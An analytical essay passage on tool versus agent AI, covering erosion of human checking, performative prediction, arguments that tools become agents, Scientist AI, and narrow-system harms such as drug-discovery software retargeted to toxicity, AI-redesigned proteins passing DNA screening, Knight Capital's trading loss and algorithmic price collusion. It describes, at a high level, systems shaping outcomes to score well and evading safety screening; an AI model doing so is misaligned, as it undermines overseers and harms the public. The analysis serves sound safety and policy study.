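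This danger requires a system that can affect something outside its own calculation, such as another computer. A tool on an isolated machine with a fixed budget has few opportunities to do that. The danger also requires a search that people cannot follow. A participant in Grace's reading group remarked that anyone can pause a conventional problem-solving program and predict its next steps exactly. The participant suspected that only opaque methods, such as neural networks, could produce an agent by accident. That was more reassuring in 2014 than it is now, because large language models are neural networks. Gwern writes that the worry had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, imitated agents well after learning only to predict text.

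Some advisers avoid most of these problems because they have very little information. A commenter on Armstrong's post described an AI that receives a set of axioms and a mathematical statement, tries to prove or disprove the statement, and then resets, carrying nothing over to the next problem. It has no information about people, so it can't plan around them. A much simpler program could check its proofs. Another commenter replied that mathematics alone would not make such a system very useful. That commenter said it would need physics to help engineers, and could become very dangerous once it had enough information about the earth and its people.

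### Whether people keep checking

The person using a tool can prevent harm only by noticing that something is wrong. Gwern argues that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers. Suppose a tool prepares 200 prescriptions a day, a pharmacist spends a minute checking each one, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A dangerous prescription then comes up about once every 50 working days. A pharmacist who approves everything unread saves more than three hours a day and will probably see no bad result for weeks.

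Checking also takes up a larger share of the time as tools get faster. Suppose a tool takes nine minutes to prepare a recommendation and a person takes one minute to check it. If the tool becomes 100 times faster, the whole process takes about 1.09 minutes, and the person accounts for more than 90% of it. Making the tool faster still would hardly help, but removing the person would make the process about 12 times faster. Gwern applies this reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to high-speed share trading, where a firm that waits for human approval can't compete. A firm that involves few people may struggle to find and stop a fault before it loses a lot of money.

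Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players left most of the play to the program, chose among its suggestions and were supposed to catch its errors. According to Gwern, from around 2007 players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

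Chess has an exact objective, though, so a person can't notice that winning is the wrong goal. In the clinic, a receptionist might know that complicated patients are waiting even if the program doesn't count them. The value of human approval therefore depends on what the person knows that the tool leaves out. Yudkowsky admitted in his reply that he hadn't got far in working out precisely what people gain by approving a plan first.

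Armstrong concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent, but he assumed a superintelligence. With a weaker system, people can understand more of each plan and recognise more of the bad ones. They are still probably better at catching obvious catastrophes than everyday harm, as is Drexler's approval model.

### Google Maps as a test case

In *Thinking of tool AIs*, Campolo also used Google Maps as an example of a safe tool. It optimises within hard constraints, people can easily shut it down, and Campolo knew of no side effect comparable to echo chambers. In a footnote, Campolo set aside accidents involving drivers distracted by the software.

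Gwern objects that people ask for directions in order to follow them, and when enough drivers do so, they change the traffic. This can make everyone's journey longer even if the advice is right for each driver. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox. In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from S to T through either A or B.

- The roads from S to A and from B to T are narrow. Each takes n/100 minutes, where n is the number of drivers using it.
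- The roads from S to B and from A to T are wide. Each takes 45 minutes, however many drivers use it.

With 2,000 drivers on each route, everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Suppose an app finds a side street from A to B that takes almost no time. The first driver to go from S to A to B to T uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes, so the app recommends this route. Once all 4,000 drivers take it, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80. Nobody can save time by switching back, because either original route would now take 85. The app recommended the fastest available route at every stage, but everyone's journey is now 15 minutes longer than before.

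The people on the side street have 4,000 cars passing their homes, and travel times don't measure this effect on them. Limiting the app's computing power would not help them, because the route is easy to find.

Real road networks are more complicated, and the evidence about them is mixed. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app's users save 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. The estimated savings are 12.5% and 3.4% for users whom the app diverts from their original route. The researchers worked for Google. They used traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier, and expected larger savings as congestion returned.

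Results from Italy suggest that this depends on how many people use such apps. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They obtained routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and varied the share of drivers following them from 0% to 100%. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to represent imperfect knowledge. They ran each simulation ten times, changing which drivers followed the app.

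In heavy traffic, drivers used fewer road segments when everyone followed the same navigation service than when nobody did, by about 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome. Much of the traffic moved to main roads, whose share of Florence's emissions rose from 18% to 36%.

The effect on total emissions depended on the city, the service and how many drivers used it. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom's services reduced emissions per vehicle by 19–22% at full adoption. In Rome, Google Maps reduced emissions most when 40% of drivers used it, but at high enough adoption it increased them by up to 2.2% compared with no use. For Bing Maps, the best level was 20% and the largest increase was 9.1%. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, followed similar trends. It had a better objective for each trip, but this did not remove the effects of many drivers making the same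 choice.

The simulation probably exaggerates some of this crowding. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services based their routes on typical traffic and could not respond to the simulated jams their advice caused. Live services can redirect drivers when a road fills up. The results are still a reason to doubt Campolo's suggestion that Google Maps has almost no side effects. They aren't a strong case against using it, because emissions fell in many of the conditions tested and none of the results suggest a catastrophe.

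Gwern also questions whether Google Maps is passive. He assumes that Google constantly tests versions of the app on its users, keeps those that increase use, and collects data from the traffic that the app has changed, so he calls it a "secret agent" with a hidden objective. This seems to stretch the word "agent", because drivers can still ignore the advice, and Google, not the app, runs the tests and chooses between versions. But as with a recommender, such testing could favour a version that changes people's behaviour even if no part of the software planned to change it.

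### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts that he is likely to default. The extra interest makes default more likely. The paper develops a mathematical theory of such cases, which also applies to traffic forecasts.

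This example is adapted from one of theirs. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default on the terms the bank gives to someone with a predicted risk of 50%. The bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk, which raises the true default rate by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%. If the bank predicts 70%, then 74% default. It retrains its model on the new data and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the prediction soon settles at 75%, where it matches the true rate.

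Perdomo and colleagues call this prediction performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. It also forecasts the group's default rate perfectly, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong. But 5% of these borrowers would have avoided default if the bank had offered everyone the average terms.

The stable prediction isn't necessarily the one with the smallest average error once the effects of the prediction count. Let the rate on average terms be 0.5 + μ, and let each extra point of predicted risk add ε points to the true rate, so that here μ and ε are both 0.2. With squared error as the measure, the two predictions are

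stable prediction = 0.5 + μ/(1 − ε) = 0.75

prediction with the smallest error = 0.5 + μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.83

If the bank predicts that 83% of borrowers will default, about 77% do. The forecast of the group's rate is wrong by more than 6 percentage points, but the average squared error for individual borrowers falls from 0.1875 to about 0.1833, because more of them default and each person's outcome is therefore easier to guess.

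A purely predictive system can therefore score better by making people more predictable, even though it takes no action and has no goal related to lending. Gwern lists a similar problem among Bostrom's concerns about oracles (AI systems that only answer questions). Questions may be easier for an oracle to answer if it can simplify or control the world they are about. Ordinary retraining doesn't reward making people more predictable, because it treats the latest data as fixed. In the example, it stops at 75%. But if the bank tried several models on real customers and kept the one with the smallest error, it could select the 83% prediction without anyone intending it.

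Retraining can also fail to settle. If an app sends every driver to the faster of two roads, that road may become the slower one. Retrained on that day's traffic, the app sends everyone to the other road the next day. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining approaches a stable prediction when the world reacts only mildly to changes in the model and the measure of error has certain mathematical properties. Without those conditions, it may never settle.

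*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the basic theory in *Performative Prediction* assumes the world's reaction depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones. But real drivers may keep using a shortcut after the app stops recommending it, so switching off a tool might not undo its effects. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) uses a toy model of navigation to argue that a system can look good because it has shaped traffic to suit its own measure of success. People may then keep it even though a different system would serve other aims better.

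### Why tools might become agents

Even if a system that only advises is fairly safe, people may not keep it in that role. Armstrong gave one reason in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). If people ask a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which may be very good at getting things done. For almost any goal, Armstrong argued, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan. The plan could also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

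A commenter replied that someone who asks for a million paperclips and then a stop would not get an agent that makes paperclips for ever, because such an agent would disobey the instruction to stop. Another commenter pointed out that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, even if the plan was to build an agent. This only partly answers the first commenter, because a plan for an agent that doesn't stop would still fail the original request. The request would be satisfied by a plan for an agent that makes a million paperclips and shuts down.

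Armstrong's argument also depends on the tool considering plans that involve itself. Google Maps compares roads, so it can't recommend that it become a driver. A builder could try to exclude such plans from a more general tool, but would then have to recognise indirect versions, such as a plan to hire a company that uses the same software. A person would also still have to carry the plan out. Armstrong called this argument weaker than his earlier one about satisficers, and it seems most useful as a warning about very capable planners with broad knowledge.

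Gwern's two arguments don't require the tool to suggest anything. The first is economic. People mostly want results, and advice is only a step towards them. A driver would rather arrive without driving than have excellent directions, and an investor would rather have the profit than a tip that is useful for a few microseconds. Tools also have to wait for a person to check each answer, so firms with agents should outcompete firms with tools. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow this down.

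The second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material starts to crack, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs roughly 1,000. If it chooses each temperature, it can try 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, so it needs only about ten tests. Similarly, a robot that only studies random arm movements might never see one that grips an object, whereas a robot that tries its best guess can improve on that guess.

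Gwern adds a simple proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it can match any tool where acting doesn't help and do better where it does.

These points seem right, but Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include choosing which part of an image to process, which examples to train on and how long to calculate. A system can do all of these and still leave every decision about the outside world to a person. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict the moves in human games and later became much stronger by playing against itself. Its self-play affected nothing beyond the computers it ran on, and someone could use the finished program purely as an adviser. The second argument shows that good tools will probably make many internal choices. It also supports agents that act in the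 world, but only where the necessary data can't come from records, simulations or experiments that people carry out.

Drexler's report makes the main opposing argument. Gwern summarises it as the view that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. For example, a company that needs a translation gains little from an agent that can also run a business.

### What developers have built

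Chatbots didn't fit either side's expectations very well. The first widely used ones, from late 2022, could discuss law, chemistry and cookery, but they responded only when asked a question and then stopped. That is closer to Karnofsky's general tool than to the agents his critics expected. Armstrong had suspected that a superintelligent AI might need goals at some point in its development. Chatbots were far from superintelligent, but they showed that a system can be quite general without pursuing goals of its own for long.

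Developers then connected the same kind of model to web browsers, files and command lines. By 2026, people could buy coding agents that write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. Some ask permission before running a command, but the user can turn this off, which changes a tool into an agent in a second. A user might do so for much the same reason that the pharmacist stops reading prescriptions.

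Karnofsky was therefore right that programmers can separate calculation from execution, but this also makes it easy to put them back together. He had suggested that anyone who released an AGI as an agent to gain power would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of greed. Developers usually release today's weaker agents for the more ordinary reason that customers want the job finished for them. Gwern's economic argument has held up well here, and Yudkowsky had already noted that most software acts without asking for approval, as a car does when it adjusts the fuel mix.

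YouTube's recommender also illustrates the learning argument. In a May 2019 talk quoted by Gwern, the lead researcher on a paper about the system explained the benefits of replacing a model that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. The researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The new version still only displayed videos, so it would count as a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but its developers had trained it in a way that rewarded taking account of how its recommendations would affect people later. The talk is good evidence of what a developer considered an advantage, though only weak evidence of what happened to users.

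Tools that only advise have also remained in use. Many people use chatbots only for answers, and most drivers still drive themselves with directions from a map app, even though driverless taxis operate in several cities. Drexler seems to be right where people want a bounded result and can easily use it. His argument is weakest for long jobs made of many small steps, such as programming, where checking every step takes a large share of the time.

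### Proposals to keep AI from acting

Some researchers accept that the pressure to build agents is strong and want to resist it by design or by law. The most developed technical proposal is Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, a system that returns the probability that a proposed answer is true. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to pursue it.

The design avoids the problem in the council example because builders train the system to give correct probabilities, with no extra reward for persuasive answers. The argument that more computing power makes the system safer applies only to the eventual result of training. It doesn't show how far a particular system still is from the correct probabilities, or guarantee that nothing resembling a goal appears during training.

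Performative predictions, which affect the outcomes they predict, create a further difficulty. Suppose people ask whether a bank will fail this month, and everyone sees the answer. An answer of 5% might reassure depositors and keep the risk at 5%. An answer of 90% might start a panic that makes 90% correct. Since either answer could prove accurate, builders can't use accuracy alone to choose between them. They could instead define the correct answer as the probability that the bank would fail if nobody saw the forecast, which has only one value. But people would then have to judge for themselves how publishing the forecast would change the risk.

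The design also cannot prevent people from building an agent around the Scientist AI. A short program could list a thousand possible actions, query the Scientist AI for the probability that each would achieve some goal, and carry out the one most likely to succeed. The combination would be an agent even if the Scientist AI remained passive. Bengio and colleagues propose a related arrangement as a safeguard, in which the system estimates the risk of an agent's actions and blocks those above a threshold. Even with a strict threshold, small risks can add up over many actions.

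The 2025 paper proposes a research plan, so its safety argument is still mainly theoretical. A convincing test would have to show that a large model of this kind answers difficult questions about as well as an ordinary one. It would also have to show that the model's probabilities stay reliable in unfamiliar situations, where Cohen and colleagues found that predictors of human behaviour are least trustworthy.

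Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to prevent people from building them, partly by limiting computing power, and to encourage tools that lack at least one of the three properties.

This proposal has an advantage in that it doesn't rely on every company choosing to give up the profits from agents. But it assumes that officials can tell how autonomous a system is, and that a system without autonomy will stay that way. The history of chatbots casts doubt on the second assumption, since companies added autonomy to models that were already general and fairly intelligent. The proposal would be easier to enforce for narrow systems. Nobody can turn a route planner into a general agent by connecting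 it to a command line, because it has information only about roads.

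## Harm from narrow systems that have no goals of their own

A route planner can do little harm beyond making traffic worse, but equally narrow software in another field can do far more damage without becoming an agent. The severity depends mainly on how dangerous the field is, how many people the system affects, how quickly the damage builds up and whether anyone can undo it.

A rough formula combines most of these factors:

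total harm = harm per person per day × people affected × days until someone stops it

A pricing program that costs each of ten million drivers one cent a day does $36.5 million of damage if nobody stops it for a year. A faulty trading program that loses $10 million a minute does the same damage in under four minutes. In both cases, a court could order somebody to pay the money back. But if a program's output helps someone make a poison, switching the program off won't reverse any deaths the poison has already caused.

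The formula includes neither generality nor goals. A general system may well score higher on every factor, because it can work in more fields and attract more users, but a narrow system can still be dangerous if just one or two factors are high enough.

### Software that designs molecules and proteins

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues published a demonstration of how drug-discovery software could be misused. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) explains that an arms control conference had invited the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to talk about misuse. The company's software searches for molecules that could become medicines, and normally penalises toxicity. For the talk, the researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead. Within hours the software had listed 40,000 molecules that it rated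 as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. The researchers did not make any of them.

The run fits Drexler's description of a service, since it ended within hours and produced only a list. The software searched much as it would for a medicine, but people had given it a different objective.

Nobody came to harm, and it is hard to say how much harm the list could have done. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, points out that the exercise showed how easily people can redirect such software, not that the molecules are as toxic as predicted. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay objected that the world already has enough chemical weapons without AI. This is a fair point about marginal risk, because someone who wants to poison people could use a known substance. A list of new ones adds danger only if it makes an attack easier or deadlier. But the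 researchers who ran the exercise warned that many companies make chemicals to order, with few checks on new toxic ones.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous genes. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested whether AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that this software would miss them. Thousands of the redesigned versions passed. A team from several organisations then updated the software, which now catches far more of them.

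The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* collected comments from scientists outside the project. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously, but said that turning a design into enough working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. The study had not tested whether anyone could make the proteins. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire thought people should be aware of the risk but not alarmed by it. The episode is encouraging because researchers found the gap and repaired it before anyone is known to have exploited it. However, the repair protects people only where companies install the new software and screen their orders.

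Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, describe biological tools such as protein-design programs as "narrow but highly capable". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from late 2024, concluded that the available studies did not suggest an immediate risk from the biological tools or language models of the time. It also found many of those studies speculative or weak in their methods, so its conclusion partly reflected a lack of evidence.

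Later assessments express more concern. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an index that the research institute created with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The index placed 13 of 57 leading tools, or about 23%, in its "Red" category of high concern. The rating reflects what a tool could help someone do, not how likely an attack is. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* reports steady but incremental progress in biological tools during 2026 and warns that capabilities are outpacing governance.

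Narrow tools may also become more dangerous when people combine them with general systems. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that AI agents can already choose and operate several biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. When only specialists can use a tool, its difficulty gives some protection against misuse. An agent that runs the tool for anyone who asks would remove part of that protection, even if the tool did not change.

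### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-documented accident involves much simpler software. On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, a US financial firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC (2013), the US financial markets regulator, traced the failure to two mistakes. In 2005 the firm had moved a section of code, which broke a function that it no longer meant to use but had left in the program. In late July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, some customers' orders triggered the broken function, which did not register when an order was complete, so the program kept sending more orders.

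While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight Capital's trading program sent over 4 million orders into the market. The firm lost an average of about $170,000 a second. The error brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Each task had a clear end, because a customer wanted a certain number of shares, but the program failed to track when it had reached that number. Knight had also set limits on the total capital it would put at risk, but its controls could not block orders that exceeded them. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. The firm had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

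Knight's program was ordinary automation that did not learn from data or search for the highest-scoring option, and few people would call it AI. The accident shows that a fast enough program can do serious damage without intelligence or goals. But it doesn't support Campolo's argument about proxies, because Knight's program, unlike the clinic's, malfunctioned, and better testing would have prevented the loss.

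The accident also gives defenders of tools some support. If an employee had needed to approve each order, at one a second, only 2,700 could have gone out in 45 minutes, and the employee would probably have noticed something odd well before then. Knight would not have accepted that delay in normal trading, but a rule that paused the program after an unusual number of orders would have slowed trading much less and might have saved the firm.

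### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing programs can cause harm that is small for each customer but large in total. Normally, if one of two petrol stations raises its price, drivers go to the other. Both would earn more if neither undercut the other, but agreeing not to undercut is illegal in most countries. Pricing programs may reach the same result without an agreement.

Suppose each station earns 10 a day while both prices are high. A station that undercuts its rival earns 14 a day until the rival reacts. Both then earn 7 a day during a three-day price war, after which prices recover. If the rival reacts after one day, undercutting earns 14 + 3 × 7 + 2 × 10 = 55 over six days, while keeping the price high earns 60. If the rival takes three days to react, undercutting earns 3 × 14 + 3 × 7 = 63, which is more than keeping the price high. Fast software can therefore weaken competition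 just by reacting quickly to price cuts.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. After each action, it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

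Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to later profits. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, an old value of 5, a profit of 0.3 and a best next value of 5.2 give a new value of about 5.04. The program usually picks the action with the highest value, but at first it often tries random ones.

In the main experiment, two programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. Each program therefore had 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 numbers, one for each price in each situation. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

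The researchers measured the result as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so 0% means normal competition and 100% means that the firms earn as much as a monopoly. The programs reached about 85%. In this market, each firm's profit is about 0.223 per round under competition and 0.337 under monopoly. A gain of 85% gives about 0.320, which is 44% more than the competitive profit. With three firms the profit gain fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

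Calvano and colleagues found that the programs had learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. When they forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its own price in the next round, by 13% in the most common case, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3–4% on average.

Limiting the planning horizon worked well in these simulations. When the researchers lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the fixed list of prices. The gain rose slightly at even lower values of δ but stayed small. Removing the programs' memory also brought prices close to the competitive level. Like MONA, these limits act on what causes the harm. A cap on computing power would have done little, since the whole table fits on an old phone. But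 a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to choose a short-sighted program.

The main doubt about the experiment is that the programs learned slowly. With one typical setting, they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at one price every five minutes. But prices began to rise much earlier, and firms can train programs in a simulation before using them.

### Evidence from petrol stations

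Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce that they use it, so the researchers inferred its use from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as a user if at least two of four measures of this behaviour changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly around the summer of 2017.

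Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict which individual stations would adopt it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, report in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by roughly 15%. Stations with no nearby competitor gained much less, and the published study found no increase for them. This is what one would expect if the software raises margins by weakening competition, since these stations faced none nearby.

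In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only when all the stations had adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none had. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price increase, a pattern that resembles the punishment in the simulations.

The estimates depend on whether the researchers identified the right stations, and they have changed over time. Assad's 2020 working paper put the average increase at 9%, and at 28% where both stations in a two-station area adopted. The pattern has stayed the same, so it is more convincing than any single figure.

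A station's margin is a small part of the price of fuel. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre, a 15% increase in its margin adds 1.2 cents to the price, or 60 cents on a 50-litre tank, which few drivers would notice. But drivers suing users of the pricing software Kalibrate estimate that each extra cent per gallon costs Californians $134 million a year (Rico, 2026, *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*). The court has not yet decided whether the software raised prices.

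In Brazil, the software company Aprix recommended daily prices to petrol stations, but each station's manager had to approve them. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes a study by economists at CADE, the Brazilian competition authority. They compared Aprix's clients with other stations in the same municipality and found that petrol prices rose by about 0.5–0.8% more at the clients' stations. The economists called the difference small and warned that something other than the software could explain it.

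The Brazilian figure is a percentage of the price, not the margin, which makes it look far smaller than the German one. If a station's margin is a tenth of its price, a 0.8% price increase raises the margin by 8%. If the software did cause the increase, the managers' approval didn't prevent it. Managers judge a recommendation by whether it is good for the station, so they have little reason to reject a slightly higher price.

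This kind of harm may occur without the learned punishments. Calvano and colleagues mention programs that set prices too high because they ignore competitors when estimating demand. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines that possibility and describes growing evidence, including from the US rental market, that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice.

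Language models remove one obstacle, since they can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that firms can use them in many markets with only written instructions. But the results depend heavily on the setting. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that identical language-model agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when the agents differed in how much they valued later profits, and to 7% when they had access to different data. Adding more competitors or pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also disrupted the high prices, but two language models of different sizes still kept prices high. These agents are more general than the programs in the earlier simulations, and on this evidence generality doesn't make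 the problem reliably worse.

### Whether the user is to blame

One could object that people cause these harms and the software is only their tool. This objection is most convincing for misuse. The drug-discovery software ranked toxic molecules highly because its users asked for them, and if someone used such a molecule as a poison, a court would rightly blame that person rather than the software.

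But who is to blame for a harm is a separate question from how to prevent it. A pharmacist keeps strong medicines behind the counter because access to them affects what people can do, even though a thief is responsible for the theft. A design tool matters for prevention to the extent that it adds to what a malicious person could already do. It may add very little for known poisons, but more if it helps someone get past a safeguard.

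The objection applies much less well to pricing. A station owner who installs the software wants more profit, which is legal, and may not know what rivals have installed. In the German areas with two or three stations, margins rose only after all the stations had adopted it. No single owner caused the rise, and each could truthfully deny having made any agreement with the others.

### Whether existing rules are enough

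In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to spread gradually and think societies can manage many of its risks with familiar methods, including rules for particular industries. This approach suits narrow systems especially well, because a pricing or trading program belongs to an industry that already has a regulator.

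Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* explains that the SEC already had a suitable rule before Knight's accident. Since 2010 it had required brokers to control the risks that automated access to markets posed to them and to other participants. Knight broke the rule, and the SEC enforced it for the first time by fining the firm $12 million, under 3% of what the accident had already cost it. The rule didn't need to mention AI, but somebody needed to check compliance before an accident. Firms also have a strong reason to avoid this type of failure, since they bear most of the loss.

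Competition law has had some success against pricing software. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to ProPublica, RealPage agreed to stop offering software that uses landlords' confidential data for this purpose. Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge issued a final judgment concerning LivCor, one of the landlords in the case. In Brazil, Aprix agreed to keep clients' data separate, to let the competition authority, CADE, audit it and to tell CADE when its clients made up 20% of a local market.

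Those cases concern a company that collects data from competitors, whereas Calvano and colleagues' programs shared only public prices. Clark and Ershov write that in most countries a firm that adopts such a program on its own breaks no competition law, because liability depends on communication between competitors. They suggest that regulators test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts. This should be easier than investigating people, since a regulator can run a program thousands of times.

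Industry rules therefore work reasonably well where the law already recognises the harm and the regulator looks for it. DNA order screening has a different weakness, because the software can meet an outdated standard and still miss what a new design tool produces. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August 2026 that recommends nine measures, including protection for sensitive biological tools and datasets and tighter control of materials. Most of these measures extend familiar kinds of regulation, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's general approach but not the stronger claim that existing rules are enough.

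### Which of these could become a catastrophe

Some people accept that narrow systems can cause harm but argue that only an agent could cause human extinction. An agent can respond when people try to stop it, for example by copying itself elsewhere. A narrow program can't respond this way, so people usually have time to find the fault and switch it off.

| Software | Who could be harmed | Speed | Can people undo it? | Plausible worst case |
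| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petrol pricing | Millions of drivers, slightly | Months or years | Mostly, through refunds and new rules | A large total cost |
| Share trading | Investors, and others after a crash | Minutes | Partly, since exchanges can halt trading | A financial crisis |
| Design of toxic chemicals | People at the site of an attack | Minutes to days | No | Mass killing in one area |
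| Design of biological agents | Possibly people worldwide | Weeks or months | No | A pandemic |

Pricing programs could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. People would notice rising prices long before they became ruinous, and governments can cap them. Trading programs could do more harm, especially if many firms ran similar ones, but the Knight accident mainly hurt one company. A financial crisis can ruin millions of people without threatening human survival, and governments have experience ending them.

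A chemical attack could kill many people, but the chemical doesn't reproduce, so its reach depends on how much of it the attackers can make and spread. Biological attacks are the exception, because an infectious disease spreads from person to person without further help. Once the disease is spreading, its spread doesn't depend on whether the software that helped design it is still running or ever had a goal.

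This makes a catastrophe with a narrow tool possible in principle, but there would be several difficult obstacles. An attacker would have to obtain a working design, make the pathogen and release it, and public health services would have to fail to contain the disease. Nobody has shown that current tools would enable an attacker to overcome these obstacles. Extinction is less likely still, because even a very deadly disease might not reach isolated groups.

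The claim that only agents could cause extinction also leaves out the person who uses the tool. People choose goals, make plans and respond to obstacles, so a determined group with a narrow tool would include an agent. The claim may be correct if it means that a narrow program would never cause extinction by accident, but that wouldn't by itself make a world with only narrow programs safe from extinction.

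### How laws decide which systems to cover

How legislators decide what a law covers matters a great deal for narrow systems. The European Union's AI Act attaches its high-risk duties to particular uses, such as recruitment, school admissions and decisions about credit. Once those duties take effect, they will cover a bank's program for assessing loans even if it is small enough to run on a laptop. They will not cover every harmful use, because the list omits petrol pricing and share trading, and the Act exempts software built solely for scientific research. A use-based law has the same weakness as the clinic's rule about complicated patients, since somebody has to notice a problem before adding it to the list.

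New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 instead apply based on the scale of a model or the size of its developer. This makes sense for dangers that come with general ability, because the most capable general models need enormous computing power and only a few companies can afford them. Regulators also don't have to predict how people will use a model. But neither a table of 3,375 numbers nor Knight's trading program would reach such a threshold. Most specialised biological models probably wouldn't either, since they usually need far less computing power than the largest language models.

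Legislators could set a lower compute threshold for dangerous fields. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even the lower threshold would not cover a small model that was unusually good at one dangerous task.

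Some rules apply whether or not a program counts as AI. The SEC's rule on market access applies to any broker with automated access, so it covered Knight's old-fashioned program. The drivers suing over Kalibrate rely on an amendment to California's competition law that took effect in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*. The amended law covers pricing algorithms of any size. For aggregate harm and accidents, this approach seems better than a threshold based on computing power, because a program's size is a poor guide to how many people it affects or how fast it acts.

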